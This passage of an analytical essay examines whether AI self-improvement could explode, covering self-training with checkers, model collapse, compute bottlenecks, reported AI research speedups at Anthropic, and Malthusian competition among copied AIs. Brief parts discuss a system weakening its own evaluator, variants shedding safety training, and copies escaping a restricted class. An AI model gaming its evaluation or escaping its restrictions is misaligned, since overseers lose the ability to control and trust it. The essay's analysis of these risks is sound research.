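### Models trained on their own output

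A system that improves its language model, and not only the code around it, needs training data. To do this without people, it must produce much of that data itself. This could work because verifying an answer can be easier than generating one. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply two candidates and check the result. If a model can pick out its better answers and train on those, its later answers may improve.

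How well this works depends on the checker. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. A checker that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones keeps 180 right and 80 wrong, so 69 percent of the new training set is correct, up from 20 percent. If the checker accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, the share stays at 20 percent, however many answers the model produces. A model that checks its own work may still have the misconception that caused a mistake. It could then accept wrong answers more often than right ones and get worse.

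*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence on whether language models can improve their own answers. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Experiments published in 2024 found that without outside feedback, language models could not correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. The models in these experiments revised their answers without being retrained. They are also old now, and newer models may be better at catching their own mistakes.

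Another problem is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety. Suppose a rare word appears in one document in a thousand, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if the models copy frequencies perfectly, the first new training set has a 37 percent chance of missing the word. Once it is missing, no later model can bring it back, because each learns only from a model that was never trained on it. Fresh text from outside would restore the word. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which even a tiny share of machine-written data could cause a form of collapse, so that adding more data stopped helping.

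The word disappears in this example because nothing selects for it. An external checker can change the outcome by adding information the model lacks. If a model is right 20 percent of the time, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct, and a perfect checker can identify it for the model to learn from. The checker can't help with problems the model never gets right. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing themselves became superhuman on data they had generated, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

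Such a checker can run on the same machine as the model, since "external" here means only that the check does not rely on the model's own opinion. Benthall's sealed computer could contain a chess program, a proof checker or a compiler, so cutting off outside data would not be enough to stop self-improvement in mathematics or programming.

Outside such fields, good checkers are harder to find. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement works reliably when it has external signals to guide it. Open-ended self-improvement remains limited, partly because nobody can automatically verify the judgments it needs most, such as what to work on and what counts as better. Some researchers are trying to let the checker improve as well. In Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, with limits on how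 far the standard can move at each stage. The idea is sensible, but a system that can change its own evaluation may make it easier to pass instead of improving it.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also ask whether there is a threshold a system must cross before it can keep improving without help. They start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began to study machines that build other machines. He thought that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above that level can build ones at least as complex as itself. He linked the threshold to the ability to reproduce, which in his design requires both a working machine and a tape that describes it.

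The threshold proposed for language models is introspection, meaning the ability of a system to simulate its own workings and try out changes to them. The idea rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as an input, some program carries out that procedure on its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that contains a description of itself, runs the description on a simulated computer and uses the results to modify itself. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement, and that their construction is equivalent in a defined sense to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

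The paper concludes from a review of experiments that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can report on some of what they do, but there is no evidence that they have access to a full description of themselves. The paper bases its claim that current models fall below the threshold on an assessment of their architecture, and acknowledges that the theorem alone doesn't imply it. Nobody has a measure of complexity that would show where the threshold lies.

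If von Neumann's threshold applied to AI, systems below it would be close to an ideal restricted class. Each could build only systems simpler than itself, so its successors would stay in the class and become steadily simpler. But this is an analogy, and the systems that have been built don't fit it well. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read and edit all of their own scaffold but not their language model's weights, and they still produced better agents. Self-reference can also be very simple and bring no improvement, as in a quine, a program of a few lines that prints its own code.

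It's also unclear what counts as the system. A language model on its own can't read its weights, but an agent running on the computer where those weights are stored could copy them, train the copy on new data and test whether it does better, without understanding what any of the weights mean. Human developers work in much the same way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang allow for partial improvement below their threshold, and trial and error might make that improvement quite large.

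### Does every experiment plateau?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the strongest claim about this record, that every experiment explicitly designed to test the intelligence explosion has shown modest gains over one or two cycles, followed by a rapid plateau.

This is not true of every experiment. The average score in the Self-Taught Optimizer rose for three rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the line of agents leading to the best one had a setback at round 56 but later beat every earlier agent. That line contains at least three successive self-modifications, and the score rose from 20 to 50 percent, which is hard to call modest.

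His main example is OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains, he says, level off after two to four additional reasoning steps. This doesn't test the claim, because a reasoning step isn't a cycle of self-improvement. A model that thinks for longer about one question may answer it better, but it starts the next one with the same capabilities as before.

El Louadi also reports that between 2021 and 2025, annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose severalfold. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so annual gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, whether or not AI research is getting harder.

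A narrower version of his claim is much better supported. None of these systems has shown sustained, open-ended improvement without people. In each case, people chose the goal or the benchmark, set the budget and decided which parts could change. The surveys from 2026 also conclude that the loops remain limited, and El Louadi is right that this record contains no example of what Good described.

How much that should reassure us depends on what the systems could change. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine never altered their language models, so a plateau in either wouldn't show that a system that retrains its own model would also plateau. AlphaEvolve's savings did extend to the training of later Gemini models, but people ran that training, and we can't tell from one saving of 1 percent whether the next will be larger or smaller. A more direct test would have a system train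 its successor, which would then train the next, for several generations with the same budget each time, and measure whether the improvements grew or came faster.

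## Compute limits and the measured speed of AI research

The most important AI systems today are large trained models, which developers improve by running experiments on a limited stock of chips. AI does a growing share of this research, so each model can help produce the next without new hardware. We would learn much more about current AI from a result about this class than from a result about scaffolds around a frozen model. Whether the class is non-explosive depends on how much research a laboratory can get out of the same chips once AI makes research labor almost free.

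### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues separate three kinds of feedback. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a trained model. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC and designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips. Davidson and colleagues give very rough guesses about each loop, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

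| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 10^5 times |

The last column is in units of effective computing, so a chip whose software becomes twice as efficient counts as two chips.

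The slowest loop, which requires building factories, is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and if they also improve the design of robots even slightly, output more than doubles. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90 percent when all three loops are running. Fixing the number and type of chips therefore removes the strongest feedback loop but leaves the fastest one. A loop that requires years to build a factory can't begin with a fast takeoff, but one that requires a three-month training run might, especially since fine-tuning a trained model takes much less time.

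The limits on software efficiency are too distant to offer much protection against a rapid intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI to match the best human experts will take 10^29 operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain, and they guess, with wide uncertainty, that a further ten-million-fold gain is possible. If AI stops improving its own software early, it will probably be because research gets too hard or because there are too few chips.

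### Many researchers, few chips

An AI researcher with no chips for experiments can only think. Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour (human and AI) and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

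With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, it simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). Suppose K and L both start at 1, which makes F equal to 1, and K stays there. As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards nothing and F approaches 2. Unlimited free labour only doubles research effort. The result is very different for other values of σ:

| Labour, compared with the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
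| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be very high. With equal weights and a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, and a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by about 17. So proving that chips will eventually limit research would not rule out a laboratory doing a decade's work in a year.

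Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation for the growth of software efficiency, with AI labour rising in proportion to efficiency. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which is the same as r > 1.
- If σ is 1, φ + (1−γ)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1.

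One of the earlier examples, with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, has an r of 1.5. If labour can easily replace computing, the sum is 1.25 and growth explodes, but if σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the sum is 0.875 and growth fades. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so that a constant number of human researchers could cause one without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

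### Twenty-seven observations

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to salaries, and a company that responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computing can presumably replace some labour with experiments. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If σ is that high, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

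They then counted frontier-sized experiments as an input instead of raw computing. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and because those models keep growing, a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run any more of these experiments than before. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

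Data from the same companies over the same years therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates of σ would stay the same, but a changing ratio could make both wrong. The assumption is particularly bad for the second estimate because it holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs the estimate is meant to compare. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the one to three that Whitfill and Wu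 assumed.

How much compute limits research also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. In the model, a constant factor like this wouldn't change whether an explosion happens. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, each useful result would need less and less compute, and the limit on frontier-sized experiments would matter less.

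### Estimates of r

Even if chips are not a serious limit, the software loop accelerates only if the returns parameter r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues report that the research organisation Epoch AI found values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. Forethought's own 2025 estimate, which counts only cognitive input and includes kinds of progress other than efficiency, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

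Across that range, doubling research input would multiply efficiency by about 1.3 if r is 0.4, 2.3 if r is 1.2, and 12 if r is 3.6. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about an even chance of accelerating, which seems reasonable when the estimate of r is this close to 1. But the historical evidence comes from years when laboratories' staff and chips grew together, so it is hard to say how much of the return would remain if only labour grew.

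By contrast, a later economic analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, as summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, finds that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI that r combines. Better technology lets each chip supply more AI research, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks in the model are complements, so speeding up some of them helps less and less while people still do the rest slowly. The model deliberately leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training, so we can't use it to determine whether fixed hardware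 would prevent an explosion.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks of model capabilities can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Evidence of this speedup has to come from inside AI companies, and for most of 2026 it consisted of what those companies chose to report.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such figures. Claude writes about 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues collect others. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, the model Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time. Staff surveyed for that model's system card, the safety document released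 with it, thought it made them about four times as productive.

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that Anthropic's chart of these figures shows no cases of AI completing research tasks entirely by itself.

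System cards also report results on programming tasks from AI research. Models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, such as making training code run faster, even when people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The models usually fail on complex debugging problems.

These figures describe tasks, while the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns overall progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra computing or other inputs. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. So Anthropic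 had not concluded that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the rate of progress, even when Claude was writing most of the code.

### METR's outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to being an independent check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

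The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If we simply take 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

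The number depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different treatments of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. Including unreleased models also makes a large difference. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks this reading fails once internal models are included.

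METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be its most useful finding for the question of fixed chips, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reasons seem sincere, but the public still has little of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

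### How twelve times becomes twice

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the figure of 1.9 times.

Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like this. The 1.9 is also an average since October 2025, while the twelve comes from people using the newest model.

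But we should expect a large gap even if the employees are right. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit the total gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster software cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web reports that this has happened at Anthropic, where people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

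Scarce computing can shrink the gain in the same way. In the worked example with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, twelve times as much labour gives 1.85 times as much research effort. That is close to METR's 1.9, and would mean that Anthropic had already had most of the speedup it could ever get from extra labour. But a σ of 1 fits just as well if labour's weight is 26 percent, since 12^0.26 is also about 1.9. Then a thousandfold increase in labour would make research effort six times as large, and effort could keep growing as labour increased further. We can't tell which σ is right from one pair of numbers, and the 1.9 isn't proof of either a bottleneck or an approaching explosion.

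Cunningham and colleagues describe a related pattern, which they call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of training. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some processes also have low limits of their own. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast.

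They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. This matters for Cotra's warning that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the feedback stays at least as strong as it is now, but progress could be very fast for a year and then slow down.

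### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether the feedback can sustain itself. They ask whether progress would go on accelerating if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their simplified model it does if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

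They estimate the return to research, r, at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last number at 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

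If software efficiency doubles, the model's score rises by about 4.5 points. Each point raises research effort by roughly 15 percent, which compounds to a doubling over 4.5 points. With an r of 1, that is just enough to keep progress going at the same pace. If research effort rose by less, progress would slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues use the staff survey to compare the 15 percent threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. Because this is below the threshold, they conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about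 4 percent.

The 15 percent threshold could easily be wrong. The figure of efficiency tripling each year is a 2024 estimate, and a newer estimate is tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research input has been growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is above 15 percent.

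Their middle number is also probably rising. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled, that would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But research effort includes experiments as well as labour, so it almost certainly rose by less than productivity did. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and the newer figures make it somewhat more plausible.

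Even then, the acceleration might be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at mathematics, optimising algorithms and other work that computers can check, but much more slowly at tasks that depend on scarce data or judgement. Such an explosion would matter a great deal, but it would not necessarily take AI far beyond people at everything.

### Fifteen-minute tasks

Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker, and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies on OpenAI's published data on real research tasks inside the company. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was similar to the rest of the period. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of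 the time on coding tasks of about three hours.

If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and each succeeds or fails independently, an AI with an 86 percent success rate will complete all ten only about 22 percent of the time. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because in practice an AI can sometimes notice a failure and try again. But it shows why a system that is good at short tasks may be far from able to run a project.

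Naam is convincing about autonomy, but a speedup does not require autonomy. METR found that much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, and an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still help a person get much more done. At least for Anthropic, METR's November findings also count against Naam's September argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

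In a follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's models complete with 80 percent reliability grew between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark or the AI 2027 scenario (a well-known forecast of rapid takeoff) had implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has published nothing as detailed. He and METR may both be right, since they looked at different companies and measured different things.

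### Two papers, both rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research, which benchmarks mostly leave out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed character. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

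The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team polled beforehand wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

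A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in their own way. METR's assessment also covers internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which may have better judgement than Opus 4.8.

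If the result holds for newer models, human judgement could limit research much as a fixed stock of chips would. AI can make the engineering nearly effortless, but somebody still has to decide which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach. It is unclear how much this would slow a leading laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of such a laboratory's progress comes from open-ended research and how much from raising a known score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly by being persistent and finding easy results. If he is right, an AI might make a lot of progress with mediocre judgement.

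### Holding the chips fixed

None of these measurements comes from a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this does not show that progress would have accelerated if compute had stopped growing.

There is some reason to think it matters. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In pre-training, efficiency rose by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models and 1.5 times a year at small scale. To illustrate what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which capability is

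C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is stuck at 100, capability rises as A goes from 1 to 100, reaching 10,000, and then stops. An AI could go on discovering better algorithms forever, but it wouldn't have the computing to make use of them.

If this were true of real AI, fixed hardware would come much closer to guaranteeing a non-explosive class. But Gundlach's finding has another explanation. Companies expected to have more computing every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms. Training runs could also still grow with a fixed supply of chips. A company that uses 10 percent of its computing for final training runs could make one run ten times as large by pausing everything else, including its experiments, though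 it could do this only once.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure how easily labour can replace computing (σ) by randomly giving some teams more of one or the other. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The survey probably wouldn't settle the question, because managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough. If labour and computing have equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.3 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.5 when σ is 2. Ten times the labour multiplies it by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively. A laboratory could test for this larger difference by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour while keeping their computing for experiments the same.

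## Malthusian models of competing AIs

A laboratory with one good AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips will hold, and its rivals can do the same with theirs. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than total output, wages fall to near subsistence. According to a book review at Econlib, his model is a "colossal failure" for biological humans but will finally hold once people can copy minds like software.

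To see how the mechanism works, suppose that the amount of land never changes and that total output is

Y = A × p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the number of people and α is a number between 0 and 1. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. With α = 0.5, twice as many people produce 41 percent more, so each of them gets 29 percent less. Malthus assumed that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. A better plough therefore makes people richer only until there are more of them. With the same α, technology that is twice as good ends up supporting four times as many people, all as poor as before.

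Malthus's mechanism holds down each AI's income, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require any of the AIs to be rich. Competition therefore doesn't rule one out, even if every AI earns only what it costs to run and has nothing to spend on improving itself, and even if rivals copy every improvement so that none of them gets ahead.

### Workers that anyone can copy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, applied the theory to emulated people, whom he called uploads. In one of his examples, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She accepts if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, the copy can start out in debt for its own computer and still be glad to exist. Each new copy competes with the existing lawyers, so wages fall, and uploads who reason this way keep making copies until wages reach the lowest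 level they will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to produce this result, even if most refuse to take part, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one worker, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $1 an hour and training a lawyer costs $10 million. If a thousand copies each work 10,000 hours, training adds $1 an hour, and each copy has to earn at least $2 an hour. If a million copies each work that long, training adds a tenth of a cent an hour.

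Low pay per copy is compatible with very fast growth in total output. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson took a standard growth model and added machines that can do any human job. Computer prices halve every two years, and factories make as many machines as the market demands. Without the machines, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles about every 18 months. Investors buy another machine as long as its earnings cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper, so pay per machine falls in step with the price of computers. The model then implies the following path once machines do nearly all the work:

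| Years | Total output | Pay per machine | Number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 1/8 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 | 1/32 | 2,900 |

A machine that earns 1/32 of the original wage can still pay for its hardware, because the hardware also costs 1/32 as much.

The growth rate depends on the assumptions. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output doubles every 27 months. If technology improves with production experience, the growth rate is far more sensitive to this exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

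Hanson's steady 45 percent growth is not evidence against an explosion, because he assumed diminishing returns partly to keep growth from going faster than exponential, as economists usually do when they want a steady solution. But he also assumed that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which favors faster growth.

In a talk on his later book about emulated workers, *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggested that their economy might double every month. At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. This would be a sudden takeoff even if no worker were smarter than the person it was copied from. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that such a scenario is not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, only "more of the same but faster". He is right about the definition, but compressing centuries of growth into a year would leave people just as little time to correct mistakes.

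### Who gets the money when chips are scarce

Most of this growth comes from using machines' output to fund more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it. Machines can't replicate this way if the stock of chips is fixed, so the class of AIs with fixed hardware excludes the main source of growth in Hanson's model.

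However, AI research can still be funded when the amount of hardware is fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 chips, each of which can run one AI worker that produces $5 of output an hour and uses $1 of electricity. If anyone can copy the workers, there will be more of them than chips, and competition will raise the rent on a chip to $4 an hour, all that remains after electricity. The workers keep nothing, while the chip owners, like the landlords in Malthus's England, profit from the rent. Together the owners collect $4,000 an hour, which they can spend on AI research.

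Competition doesn't necessarily stop the workers from funding research themselves, either. On Hanson's account, it removes spending that doesn't raise productivity. He expected selection among uploads to favour those whose choices, including investment in new skills, bring their line of copies the highest long-term return. Uploads who made copies simply because they liked having them would be numerous for a while and then lose out.

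In the long run, the fixed resource may be something other than chips. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that growth will be limited by resources such as land and energy, which investment can't expand. Technological progress could keep human wages up for a time, but the essay predicts that this progress will eventually slow and says wages may well fall below what a person needs to live. This forecast covers where growth ends, but not how fast the economy gets there.

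### Selection on a fixed stock of chips

Competition can also change what the AIs are like. Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs many variants of a system, and the variants that do best in one generation get more chips in the next. A new variant starts with 1 percent of the chips and gains 10 percent per generation relative to the rest. The ratio of its share to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is 1.1 times larger after each generation, so the variant holds half the chips when

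1.1^n = 99

The solution is n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. A variant that starts with a much smaller share, one chip in a million, needs about 145 generations, only about three times as many.

How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. If each generation means training a new model for three months, 48 generations take 12 years. They take seven weeks if a generation lasts one day, and two days if it lasts one hour.

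Once the new variant has taken over all the chips, the average system is only 10 percent better than before at whatever wins chips. Any further gain needs another new variant. If each one starts with 1 percent of the chips and the next appears when its predecessor reaches 99 percent, every 10 percent gain takes about 96 generations, which is 24 years if a generation lasts three months and four days if it lasts an hour. At the faster rate, the gains would compound to about 6,000-fold in a year if better variants kept appearing. I know of no reason to expect that they would, but selection by itself does not usefully limit how fast the systems could improve.

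Real laboratories don't have to wait for selection. They can test a new version and move every chip to it at once, which takes one generation instead of 48. The slow case applies when nobody controls which variants run and each spreads according to how well it replicates.

The blogger Beren thinks a slow takeoff leads to Malthusian competition among AIs. Beren compares AIs to bacteria because they can copy themselves using very few resources, can swap code or weights directly, and will diverge into specialists that fill every available niche. Beren expects this competition to erode the effects of safety training, since variants that put everything into acquiring power would outcompete the rest. Beren's proposed defence is to run many copies of a few similar models instead of many specialised ones.

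The same pressure makes it hard to keep AIs within a restricted class. If one copy in a million escapes the restriction and gains a 10 percent advantage per generation, its descendants will occupy half the chips after about 145 generations. Closure therefore has to hold for every copy, or somebody has to find and remove the exceptions faster than they spread.

### A Malthusian model that explodes

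The economist Michael Kremer used Malthus's assumption to explain why human population growth sped up over most of history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept the equation Y = A × p^α and added one assumption about ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and everyone can use the invention. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. The rest follows in a few steps:

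1. Population adjusts until income, A × p^(α−1), is back at subsistence. So p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
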